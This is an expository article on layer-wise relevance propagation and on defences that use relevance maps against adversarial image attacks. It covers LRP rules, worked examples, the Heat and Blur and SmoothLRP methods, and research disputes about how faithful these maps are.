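# Layer-wise relevance propagation as a defence against adversarial attacks, and attacks on the explanation itself

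## Adversarial examples and layer-wise relevance propagation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard case, an attacker shifts the brightness of many pixels in a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that labelled the original "dog" labels the altered copy "cat", often with high confidence. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013, and researchers have since found it in many applications of neural networks.

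Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method from explainable AI. It explains a single decision of a neural network by scoring how much each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, contributed to it. For an image, the scores form a relevance map, also called a heatmap or an attribution map. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* so that human experts could check a classifier's reasoning. Their maps for aeroplane photographs, for example, suggested that the blue sky around the plane contributed to the classifier's answer.

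Some researchers have since tried to use these maps to defend against adversarial attacks. A network mislabels an adversarial image for reasons that have little to do with what the image shows, so a program that inspects those reasons might detect the attack or undo it. LRP looks attractive for this because it is simple, runs quickly and works on networks that are already trained. But the map depends on the input, which the attacker controls.

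### What the attacker may change, see and know

A defence needs some limit on the attacker, since anyone who can replace the whole image can change its label. The usual limit is on a norm, a single number that measures the size of the change $\delta$ to the original input $x$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than a fixed amount $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes must stay below $\epsilon$, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest hardly change. Brama and Grinshpoun (2020), in *Heat and Blur*, give 0.031 as a common $\ell_\infty$ limit for pixel values between 0 and 1, which is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

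Attacks succeed more often when they are allowed to change each pixel by a larger amount. Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers*, attacked a network that sorts images into eight broad categories. With a limit of 10 brightness steps per pixel, they changed the network's category for 87.1% of images, and with a limit of 40 steps they changed it for 99.3%.

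The simplest way to find a harmful change is the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss $L$ (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) with respect to the input, and moves every pixel by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big).$$

Projected gradient descent repeats this in smaller steps and pulls the result back inside the limit after each one. Some attacks only need to produce any wrong label, while targeted attacks must produce a particular one.

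Researchers still disagree about why such small changes suffice. One explanation, which Brama and Grinshpoun list among several, is that small changes to many inputs add up. If the score is roughly linear near $x$, a worst-case $\ell_\infty$ change moves it by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients over all inputs, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Other researchers attribute the effect to the network's non-linearity, to decision boundaries that lie too close to the real data, or to patterns in standard datasets that predict the label well but are easily disrupted by small changes.

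Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti, 2021) uses the standard definitions, in which a white-box attacker knows the loss function and can compute its gradient, while a black-box attacker can only query the network and see its outputs. Black-box attacks are generally weaker.

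The literature on explanation-based defences tends to blur the attacker's knowledge of the defence with their access to the classifier. A static attacker targets the classifier and ignores any defence around it, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Either can have white-box or black-box access to the classifier. Brama and Grinshpoun, however, use "black-box" for scenarios in which the attacker is unaware of the defence. Two of the attacks they test, Carlini–Wagner and L-BFGS, use the classifier's gradients, which is white-box access under the ordinary definition, but an attacker who runs them in their standard form is still static.

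A good test result means more if the attacker knew about the defence. Feature squeezing, an earlier defence that coarsens the input to remove small changes, did very well against attackers who did not know about it. Brama and Grinshpoun note that it breaks easily once the attacker takes the coarsening into account. "Robust to white-box attacks" can therefore mean much less than it seems to if the attacker knew only about the classifier and not the defence.

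### From a map to a defence

These defences have three parts. A classifier assigns the input $x$ to a class $c$, an explanation method computes a relevance map $R(x, c)$ for that class, and a rule acts on the map. In input cleaning, the rule uses the map to select which parts of the image to blur, mask or restore before the classifier classifies the image again. In detection, the rule compares the map with typical maps of clean inputs and flags the input if the difference is large.

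The true class is unknown when the defence runs, so it normally explains the class that the network predicted, which is the wrong one if the attack worked. How much this matters depends on the explanation method, and even on the variant of LRP.

### How LRP shares out a score

Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints and leave the exact recipe open. Relevance starts at the output, where it equals the score $f(x)$ of the class under explanation. Each neuron passes its relevance down to the neurons that fed it, along the same connections that carried the signal up. A neuron must pass on exactly what it has, and what it has is the sum of what arrives from above. The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer:

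$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}.$$

Conservation of relevance means that the pixel scores sum to the output $f(x)$. This lets a reader treat each score as a share of the output, but it doesn't guarantee that the shares reflect how each pixel affected the prediction. Bach and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier where $f(x)$ is divided in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The shares would add up correctly, but every pixel would carry the same sign as the prediction, including pixels that had lowered the score.

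The basic rule avoids this by keeping the signs. Let $a_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight from it to neuron $j$ in the next layer, so that $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ is what $i$ contributes to $j$. Then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j .$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the relevance of neuron $j$ among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. An input whose contribution is opposite in sign to the total receives relevance opposite in sign to that of neuron $j$.

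The rule assigns very large relevances when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has relevance 1 and two inputs that contributed 10 and −9.9. The denominator is 0.1, so the inputs receive 100 and −99. The epsilon rule keeps the denominator away from zero by adding a small constant of the same sign. With a constant of 0.1, the inputs receive 50 and −49.5. These add up to 0.5 instead of 1 because the constant absorbs half of the relevance. Biases, the constant terms that a network adds inside each neuron, also absorb relevance if they stay in the denominator.

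Bach and colleagues also offered a rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately and divides each group by its own total. Two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, set the weight of the groups. The original paper requires $\alpha + \beta = 1$, while later papers such as *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) put a minus sign in front of $\beta$ and write $\alpha - \beta = 1$, which has confused more than one reader of the formulas. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the same thing under both conventions, and it is the variant that matters most here, the z+ rule:

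$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\, R_j ,$$

where $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Negative weights drop out altogether. The shares are never negative and never exceed one, so the near-cancellation problem disappears.

The formula assumes that activations are never negative. This holds after a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, but it may not hold for pixels, because programs often rescale them to include negative values. Heidarizadeh and colleagues therefore use z+ in every layer except the lowest, where they use a rule that includes the smallest and largest values a pixel may take. They also set the starting relevance of the chosen class to 1 instead of its score, which changes only the scale of the map.

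### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$y = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

At $x = (2, 1)$ the first hidden neuron has the value 3 and the second has the value 1, so $y = 6 - 1 = 5$.

Under the basic rule, the output passes a relevance of 6 to the first hidden neuron and −1 to the second. The first neuron received 2 from $x_1$ and 1 from $x_2$, so it passes 4 back to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$. The second received 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, which sum to 1, so it passes −2 back to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. The total relevance is $4 - 2 = 2$ for $x_1$ and $2 + 1 = 3$ for $x_2$.

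The z+ rule drops the connection from the second hidden neuron to the output because its weight is negative, so the first hidden neuron receives all 5 units of relevance. It splits them two to one between the inputs, which receive 3.33 and 1.67.

Both maps add up to 5, so both conserve relevance, but they rank the inputs in opposite orders. This is because $x_2$ also suppresses the second hidden neuron, which would otherwise lower the output. The basic rule includes this effect in $x_2$'s relevance, while the z+ rule leaves it out because it discards that whole branch. A defence that keeps "the most relevant pixels" would therefore keep a different pixel depending on the rule used.

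### The basic rule is gradient times input

For $x$ near $(2, 1)$, both hidden neurons are active, so the network computes $2(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = x_1 + 3x_2$, and its gradient is $(1, 3)$. Multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching input at $(2, 1)$ gives $(2, 3)$, the same map as the basic rule.

This holds for every ReLU network without biases, and the proof takes a few lines. The claim is that each neuron's relevance equals its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, $R_j = a_j\, \partial f / \partial a_j$. At the output it is true because $R = f$. Suppose it is true in one layer. An active neuron in that layer has $a_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij}$, so the denominator in the basic rule cancels against the $a_j$ in its relevance:

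$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j}\; a_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = a_i \sum_j w_{ij} \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = a_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}.$$

Inactive neurons have zero relevance and pass no gradient, so they contribute nothing to either side. The claim then holds one layer further down and, by the same argument, at every layer down to the input.

In a network with biases, one has to choose between keeping the identity and having a map that adds up to the output. Keeping the bias in the denominator, as Bach and colleagues do, preserves the cancellation and therefore the identity, while leaving it out preserves the sum. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, states the identity for networks without biases. Its comparison of methods also lists gradient times input as adding up to the output only for linear models.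 This is too strict, since the network above is not linear and its scores of 2 and 3 add up to its output of 5. They do so because doubling every input of a bias-free ReLU network doubles its output.

On networks where the identity applies, LRP in its basic form contains no information beyond the ordinary gradient and the input. Carbone and colleagues remark that LRP and gradient-based attacks both rely on gradient information. An attacker who can compute gradients therefore already has most of what goes into a basic-rule map.

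### Other explanation methods

Several other methods appear in the same defences and attacks, and Sarpong and Commey define them in a common notation. A gradient map, or saliency map, shows the derivative of the score with respect to each input. It measures how sensitive the score is to a feature but ignores whether the feature is present. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) criticises it for this, arguing that a pixel should count as relevant if the classifier reacts to it and the pixel is also "on".

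Integrated gradients starts from a reference input, often all zeros, averages the gradient along the straight line from there to $x$, and multiplies the average for each feature by that feature's change from the reference. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It adds features to the input one at a time, records how much each addition changes the output, and averages over all possible orders. LIME switches parts of the input on and off at random and fits a small linear model to the network's outputs. Grad-CAM weights each feature map in the last convolutional layer of an image network by the average gradient of the class score, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part, which yields a coarse map of image regions.

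The small network shows how far these can diverge. Grad-CAM does not apply to it, and the outcome of LIME depends on settings, but the rest are easy to compute at $x = (2, 1)$:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 3 |
| LRP, basic rule | 2 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| Shapley values, absent inputs set to 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
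| LRP, z+ rule | 3.33 | 1.67 |

The two inputs tie in the Shapley row because either input alone gives an output of 2 and both together give 5, so each adds 2 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second. Integrated gradients gives the same result as the basic rule because the gradient of a bias-free ReLU network is constant along a line from the origin.

Explanation methods also disagree on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). Sarpong and Commey argue that such disagreements mostly reflect the methods' built-in assumptions and reveal little about the model. A defence's results with one kind of map are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform with another, and "LRP" is an incomplete description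 without the name of the rule.

### Where the z+ rule comes from

The z+ rule may look like a convenient hack, but it has a derivation. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) obtains it, the basic rule and others from a single procedure. The starting point is the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by a straight line. Choose a root point $\tilde{x}$, a nearby input at which the function is zero. Then

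$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i),$$

and each term is the contribution of one input relative to a neutral state. Deep Taylor decomposition applies this to one neuron at a time and passes the results down the network.

Each rule corresponds to a direction in which to search for the root. For an active neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_i w_i x_i)$, the search starts at $x$ and moves against a direction $v$ until the sum reaches zero. Input $i$ then receives the fraction $w_i v_i / \sum_k w_k v_k$ of the neuron's relevance. Setting $v = x$ shrinks all the inputs towards zero in proportion and gives the basic rule. If $v$ contains only the inputs with positive weights, the other inputs stay fixed and the result is the z+ rule.

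The second hidden neuron of the example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, shows the difference. Shrinking both inputs leads from $(2, 1)$ to the root $(0, 0)$, and the contributions are 2 and −1. Reducing $x_1$ alone leads to a closer root, $(1, 1)$, and the contributions are 1 and 0. For non-negative inputs, the second search always ends at a valid, non-negative point. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) notes that zero is not a valid root in general; a neuron with a positive bias, for example, still fires there. The same work describes the gamma rule, which uses a factor $\gamma$ to give positive contributions extra weight and approaches the z+ rule as $\gamma$ grows without limit. In practice, people use it as a compromise that removes noise but keeps some of the negative evidence.

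### Rules for transformers

The rules so far suit networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, also use attention and layer normalisation. Each output of an attention head is a weighted average of the input tokens (words or image patches). The weights also depend on the tokens, through a softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. Layer normalisation divides activations by their standard deviation.

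In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) rewrote gradient times input as an LRP rule and checked where it fails to conserve relevance. It generally fails in attention heads because the tokens affect both the values being averaged and their weights. The failure is worse in layer normalisation, where the fraction of relevance that remains is $1 - \mathrm{Var}/(\epsilon + \mathrm{Var})$. Here Var is the variance of the activations and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant in the network's code. With a variance of 1 and the usual $\epsilon$ of one millionth, about one millionth of the relevance is left.

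To fix this, they treat the attention weights and the normalising factor as fixed numbers while computing the explanation. This makes both operations linear, so the basic rule applies, and a programmer only needs to block the gradient there and then run gradient times input. The drawback is that the map assigns no relevance to whatever made the network attend to one token over another.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, restored that part. Their rule for the product of attention weights and token values splits the relevance equally between the two factors. For the softmax they expand the function at the actual input, which gives

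$$R_i = x_i \Big(R_i' - s_i \sum_j R_j'\Big),$$

where $R'$ is the relevance arriving from above and $s_i$ the softmax output. This rule does not strictly conserve relevance. Ali and colleagues had argued for strict conservation, and Achtibat and colleagues reply that a softmax over $N$ zeros still outputs $1/N$ everywhere, so that some of its output really does not come from the input and a built-in bias term ought to absorb it. They add that most variants which force conservation here become numerically unstable. For layer normalisation they arrive at much the same treatment as Ali and colleagues.

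To test the maps, Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens with a neutral value, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area means that the map better separates important tokens from unimportant ones. On a vision transformer, AttnLRP scored 6.19, against 0.80 for gradient times input and 2.53 for the method of Ali and colleagues with the epsilon rule. Most of the gain over the older method came from the gamma rule, because that method reached 6.06 when it used the gamma rule too. The new attention rules made a clearer difference in language models. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia with LLaMa 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and the older method 7.85. None of these tests involved an attacker, so they show that the maps track the model on ordinary inputs, but not whether they do so on hostile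 ones.

The LRP rules for transformers are still changing. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early transformer versions, including that of Ali and colleagues, used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward blocks between them. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found that all earlier versions had also ignored positional encoding, which represents each token's place in the sequence, so they lost the relevance that belongs to position. They propose rules that assign relevance to pairs of token and position.

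Other work tries to make LRP easier to use. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP over the record of operations that deep-learning software keeps for computing gradients, aiming to support any architecture. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes a version of the epsilon rule in one backward pass, as the input times a modified gradient. By May 2026, the AttnLRP rules had been applied to models that handle both images and text. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses them to score tokens in these models while the model produces its answer.

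### Why z+ maps hardly depend on the class

Most of the early defences used image classifiers with the z+ rule or its deep Taylor equivalent. With these rules, the map of evidence for "dog" looks almost the same as the map for "cat" in the same picture.

The small network shows how this comes about. Give it a second output, for a second class:

$$y' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

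At $(2, 1)$ this equals $3 - 2 = 1$. The basic rule gives relevances of −2 and 3, so $x_1$, which supported the first class, counts against the second. Under z+ the negative branch drops out again, all the relevance goes through the first hidden neuron, and the inputs get 0.67 and 0.33, the same two-to-one split as before. The z+ maps for the two classes therefore differ only in scale.

In a larger network the match is only approximate, but the mechanism is similar. The class enters the calculation only at the top layer, through the weights of its output neuron. Below that, every class uses the same shares, which depend only on the input and the network. Under z+ these shares are positive or zero and add up to one, so each step down is a kind of averaging. *Playing the Network Backward* notes that z+ is the same rule as Excitation Backprop, an earlier method based on a Markov chain, a random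 walk from neuron to neuron. After enough steps, the position of such a walk tends to depend little on where it started. Under the basic rule, shares can be negative or larger than one, and small differences at the top can grow on the way down.

Gu and colleagues (2018), as summarised by Brama and Grinshpoun, argued that the pixels on strong edges determine which neurons are active, whatever the target class, and that relevance flows back to those edges. The relevance maps for different classes highlight the same foreground object and differ only in their exact values.

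Contrastive variants try to recover the class from those values. CLRP, by Gu and colleagues, compares the target class's map with maps of the same image for other classes and uses the relative difference to locate the pixels that distinguish the target. It gives the competing classes a fixed weight, while SGLRP, introduced by Iwana and colleagues in 2019, weights each one by the probability the network assigns to it, so more probable classes count for more. Both methods mostly outline features that belong to the target class, although Iwana and colleagues acknowledge that the maps are not always as expected. A contrast can only recover class information that z+ has preserved. In the small network it would recover nothing, because the two maps cancel exactly once they are scaled to the same total.

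The better behaviour for a defender depends on how the defence uses the map. Suppose an attack has turned "dog" into "cat" and the program explains "cat". A z+ map will probably still trace the dog, which is useful for input cleaning, and Heat and Blur relies on it. Such a map gives less evidence to a detector that looks for signs of the wrong class. That detector should do better with the basic rule or a contrastive one, although the resulting map changes more easily when the input is tampered with.

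## Using relevance maps to clean inputs and to train models

The simplest way to clean a suspicious image is to blur it. Blurring averages away much of an adversarial change, which tends to vary from one pixel to the next, but it also removes detail that the classifier needs. A relevance map lets the defender keep the object sharp while distorting the rest.

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) describes an early method of this kind that does not use LRP. The method replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones, mostly where an activation map (a coarse map similar to Grad-CAM's) gives little weight, and then removes the resulting noise. If an attack has misled the network, the map for its top prediction may point to the wrong region. According to *CAG* (2019), a paper on generating attacks, pixel deflection uses the maps for the five most probable classes. This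 should help as long as the true class is among them. Brama and Grinshpoun instead looked for a single map that stays on the true object.

### The Heat and Blur method

Based on two sets of maps, they hypothesise that a fooled network still holds information about the true object, and that the attack only changes how the network weights that information.

For the first set, Brama and Grinshpoun took adversarial images and used SGLRP, the contrastive variant of LRP, to explain the wrong class. Some of the attacks had aimed at classes unrelated to the picture, yet in the three examples they print, the highlighted lines resemble the target object. They infer that at least some strong attacks work by amplifying minor features already in the image. The evidence is limited, since there are only three examples and people easily see shapes in faint line drawings.

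The second set used deep Taylor decomposition, which amounts to the z+ rule in most layers. Here the highest-scoring pixels lay on the true object, whichever class the map explained and whether or not the image was adversarial. The defence relies on this second observation. It has five steps:

1. Classify the suspicious image and compute the relevance map for the predicted class.
2. Mark every pixel whose relevance is more than two standard deviations above the map's mean.
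3. Blur a copy of the whole image with a Gaussian filter.
4. Copy the marked pixels from the suspicious image back into the blurred one.
5. Classify the result.

Brama and Grinshpoun also describe the marked pixels as the top 5%, but a cutoff of two standard deviations above the mean would select only about 2.3% of values in a normal distribution. Relevance maps are usually far from normal, so the share probably varies from image to image. At 5%, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels would keep about 2,500 of its 50,176 pixels.

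The width of the blur, $\sigma$, was between 0.8 and 1.2 pixels in the tests. If the adversarial change were independent noise in each pixel, a blur with $\sigma = 1$ would shrink it to about 28% of its original size. Real adversarial changes have more structure, so this figure is only a rough guide. The method blurs the background rather than erasing it because colours and textures help the classifier even without fine detail.

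The restored pixels come from the suspicious image, so any change the attacker made to them remains. This matters little if the attack spreads its changes over the whole picture. An adaptive attacker could concentrate the changes on the pixels the program will restore, and Brama and Grinshpoun also tried such an attack.

### Results against static attackers

The tests used VGG19, a standard image classifier, and photographs from the ImageNet validation set. The four static attacks were targeted Carlini–Wagner, untargeted Carlini–Wagner, targeted L-BFGS and the untargeted boundary attack. The boundary attack starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Targeted attacks aimed at a randomly chosen class. Each attack had 500 to 800 pairs of clean and adversarial images, except the boundary attack, which had 175.

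Brama and Grinshpoun kept only images that VGG19 had classified correctly and attacks that had succeeded, so accuracy before cleaning was 100% on the clean images and 0% on the adversarial ones. Cleaning brought the network's top predictions back to the right group of classes, although in some cases it restored the exact label only to a limited extent. It also caused what they call a moderate decrease in performance on clean images. A wider blur removes more of the attack but lowers accuracy on clean images further.

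These attacks are a fairly easy test for a cleaning method. Carlini–Wagner and L-BFGS search for the smallest change that produces the wrong label, and the boundary attack also ends close to the original image. Their images tend to lie just across the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance may restore the correct label. An attack that uses the largest change allowed and makes the network confident in the wrong label would be harder to undo.

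It is also unclear how much the relevance map contributed. The main comparison covers adversarial images before and after cleaning, and clean images after cleaning. It doesn't include images that were blurred with no pixels restored, or with the same number of pixels restored at random. Since z+ maps mostly follow strong edges, an ordinary edge detector would be another useful control. If it worked as well, the defence would not need an explanation method.

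### Scoring a partial recovery

Brama and Grinshpoun did not want to judge the defence by accuracy alone, because accuracy counts a tiger shark labelled "white shark" as just as wrong as one labelled "broom". If an attacker disguises a weapon as an animal, a guard may not care which kind of weapon the cleaned image shows. Some labels that count as wrong are also true of the image, such as "hay" for a photograph of a harvester in a hayfield.

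They borrowed a score from research on search engines, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which compares a ranked list with an ideal one. The ideal here is the network's ranking of classes for the clean image. Each class receives a grade $r$ based on its score in that ranking, and classes outside the small group that holds nearly all the probability receive zero. The gain of a new ranking is

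$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{j} \frac{2^{r_j} - 1}{\log_2(1 + j)},$$

where $r_j$ is the grade of the class that now stands in place $j$. The logarithm makes lower places count for less. Dividing by the gain of the clean ranking gives NDCG, so the clean image scores 1.

*Evaluation of Neural Networks Defenses and Attacks* (Brama, Dery and Grinshpoun, 2022) gives an example in which VGG19 classifies a clean photograph of a toy poodle as 62% "toy poodle" and 37% "miniature poodle". The two classes receive grades of 0.505 and 0.495. The fast gradient sign method swaps them, which puts "miniature poodle" first with its grade of 0.495, and the score for first place is 0.977. A targeted Carlini–Wagner attack puts "snowmobile" first, which has a grade of zero, so the score is 0. Both attacks are complete successes when measured by accuracy.

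In the Heat and Blur tests, the first-place score before cleaning was close to 0 for targeted attacks and about 0.5 for untargeted ones. Untargeted attacks often promote a class that was already ranked near the top, so the defence has less to correct.

In the poodle example, a ranking with the wrong breed on top still gets an NDCG of 0.977, so a high score after cleaning does not mean that the network has recovered the right label. The 2022 paper adds a second measure, the defence reciprocal rank, which depends on the rank and confidence of the correct class. The poodle ranking gets 0.476 on this measure, and no ranking with a wrong class on top can exceed 0.5. Brama and colleagues used both measures to test three other defences, but not Heat and Blur.

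### A map that ignores the attack

After a successful attack, the marked pixels can lie on the true object only because z+ maps hardly depend on the class. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) proved in *When Explanations Lie* why the class has so little effect on these maps in deep networks.

Each step of the z+ rule multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every input vector into a multiple of the same output vector. The top layer can then change the overall scale of the relevance map but not its pattern.

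A small example shows how quickly the relevance for different classes can converge. Suppose every layer has two neurons. At each step, the first neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron in the layer below and 30% to the second, while the second neuron passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. One class starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, and another starts with all of it on the second. After one step, the classes have 0.70 and 0.40 of their relevance on the first neuron. After two steps they have 0.61 and 0.52, and after five steps these shares differ by about 0.002.

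Real networks behave similarly. Sixt and colleagues compared the map for an image's true class with the map for a randomly chosen class, using a structural similarity score where 1 means identical. The z+ rule and related methods scored very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In a second test, they replaced the relevance at the top of the network with random numbers and propagated it down. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the resulting maps pointed in nearly the same direction for almost all of the modified rules. The exceptions were basic-rule LRP and DeepLIFT, a method that propagates differences from a reference input, both of which let negative and positive relevance mix. Using the basic rule for the last few layers and an $\alpha\beta$ rule below them helped only partly. On VGG-16, changing the class could then brighten or dim regions of the map but could not bring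 out different details within them.

Sixt and colleagues conclude that such maps do not explain the prediction faithfully, since the last layers decide the class and the map does not depend on them. This insensitivity makes Heat and Blur workable, but it also removes the main evidence for the hypothesis behind the method. Brama and Grinshpoun took the near-identical maps as a sign that a fooled network preserves its knowledge of the true class. But when Sixt and colleagues randomised the weights of VGG-16's upper layers, the maps stayed almost the same, although the network could no longer have recognised anything. The maps suggest only that the lower layers still respond to the object's outline. That may be enough for cleaning, because the defence uses the map only to locate the object and gets the label from the second classification.

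A more faithful map would make the cleaning worse, because the contrastive maps in the first set of examples marked pixels associated with the attacker's target class. Restoring those pixels would preserve the features the attack had amplified.

Relevance maps that are insensitive to the class can still be sensitive to the attack. The matrices in the proof depend on the activations, which depend on the input, so an attacker who changes the activations in the lower layers can change the pattern that the maps for all classes share. The static attacks in the Heat and Blur tests were not designed to do this, so the stability of the maps under those attacks is only weak evidence that they would remain stable against an attacker who tries to change them.

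### The reply from LRP's developers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to develop LRP, answered the criticism of the method in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They agree that a map should change when the model changes, but argue that the usual test measures this badly. Its similarity score is lowest when two maps are unrelated, so a method that outputs pure noise gets the best possible result. Gradient maps are noisy, which may explain some of their good results.

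In a different test, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 most relevant patches with patches from a blurred copy and measured how far the prediction fell. Several LRP variants found patches that mattered more to the prediction than those found by the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. Gradient times input is essentially the basic rule, so a rule that passes the test of Sixt and colleagues did worse than those variants on this one.

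They argue that LRP maps persist because strongly activated regions dominate the layers above them. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed a neuron with random weights, and the activations in one group are at least ten times those in the other. By their theorem, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a positive output. When they randomised the upper layers of VGG-16, outlines of fish and faces kept their relevance, while lake surfaces and grass still had little.

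This is a good defence against the randomisation test, but it does not address the comparison between a true and a random class, where the weights stay fixed and only the class being explained changes. The patch test also does not reliably distinguish a map that found evidence for a particular class from one that just found the object, because most ImageNet photographs show one main object and blurring it will hurt the prediction in either case.

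The two positions are compatible if a z+ map shows where the network found its features but not why one class scored higher than another. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly concludes that these maps represent the information the network used and do not score the inputs. However, Sarpong and Commey still list failed sanity checks as the typical problem of methods that change the backpropagation rules, and give guided backpropagation as their example.

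### Removing the pixels that the attack depends on

A map that reacts to the attack can also be useful, if the defender removes pixels on the basis of the map instead of restoring them. Raulf, Däubener and colleagues, in *SmoothLRP*, published in 2021, tried this. SmoothLRP adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting maps:

$$\bar{R}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_i(x + \eta)\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

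Raulf and colleagues first added random noise to copies of an image to make the relevance maps less noisy, and 50 copies with $\sigma = 0.05$ produced minor improvements. They noticed that relevance scores varied more between the copies when the image was adversarial. Because an attack depends on a finely tuned change, they reasoned that random noise might disrupt it. The pixels whose relevance varies most might then be the ones that support the wrong label.

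They attacked the first 300 ImageNet validation images with projected gradient descent and succeeded on 253. For each of the 253, they computed the variance of every pixel's relevance over the 50 copies and flagged the image if the average variance was above a threshold, which they had set using 20 other images and their adversarial versions. This flagged 138 images. In each flagged image, they turned the 1,000 pixels with the highest variance white and repeated this until the predicted label changed. The new label was correct in 44 cases, which is 32% of the flagged images and 17% of all the successful attacks.

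Raulf and colleagues computed the maps using the epsilon rule with a constant of one billionth, which is practically the basic rule. This suits the purpose, since a z+ map would probably have varied less. But they give no false-alarm rate for clean images, and no result for whitening 1,000 random pixels, which might also change some of the wrong labels. They call the results preliminary because the dataset was small.

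Research on input cleaning has since turned largely to generative models, which learn what clean images look like. *MANI-Pure* (2025) names Defense-GAN (2018) as an early example and DiffPure (2022), which uses a diffusion model, as a later one. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), even these methods mostly smooth the attack and rarely reverse it. Simple filters such as Gaussian blur remain weak against an attacker who takes them into account.

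### Relevance as a training signal

*PurSAMERE* (2026) describes cleaning inputs and adversarial training as two common ways to make networks robust. In adversarial training, the network learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. Relevance maps can also be used in training, which has an advantage over using them for cleaning. The trained network classifies inputs without computing a map, so an attacker has no map to manipulate.

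*CHALLENGER* (Tomani and Cremers, 2022) perturbs input features during training to keep the network from relying on a few patterns, and uses LRP to choose which features to perturb. For each batch, the method picks one of the network's most probable classes at random and computes a relevance map for that class with the epsilon rule. It then selects either the most or the least relevant features of each example. It lowers these features by a fixed amount in a quarter of the examples, raises them in another quarter and leaves the remaining half unchanged.

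The gains were largest when data were scarce. With only 30 handwritten digits for training, accuracy rose from 46.99% to 71.06%. On the full datasets, it rose from 80.00% to 81.05% for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and from 60.15% to 67.36% for Reuters news articles. Tomani and Cremers also tried choosing the features at random, a control that Heat and Blur lacks. Accuracy then improved only slightly or not at all, so the maps seem to matter. The network's confidence also matched its accuracy better in most cases, though not on Reuters.

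These results do not measure robustness, because Tomani and Cremers reported accuracy and calibration on ordinary test data and did not attack the trained networks. They included adversarial training in their comparison only as another way to raise accuracy, and it did worse.

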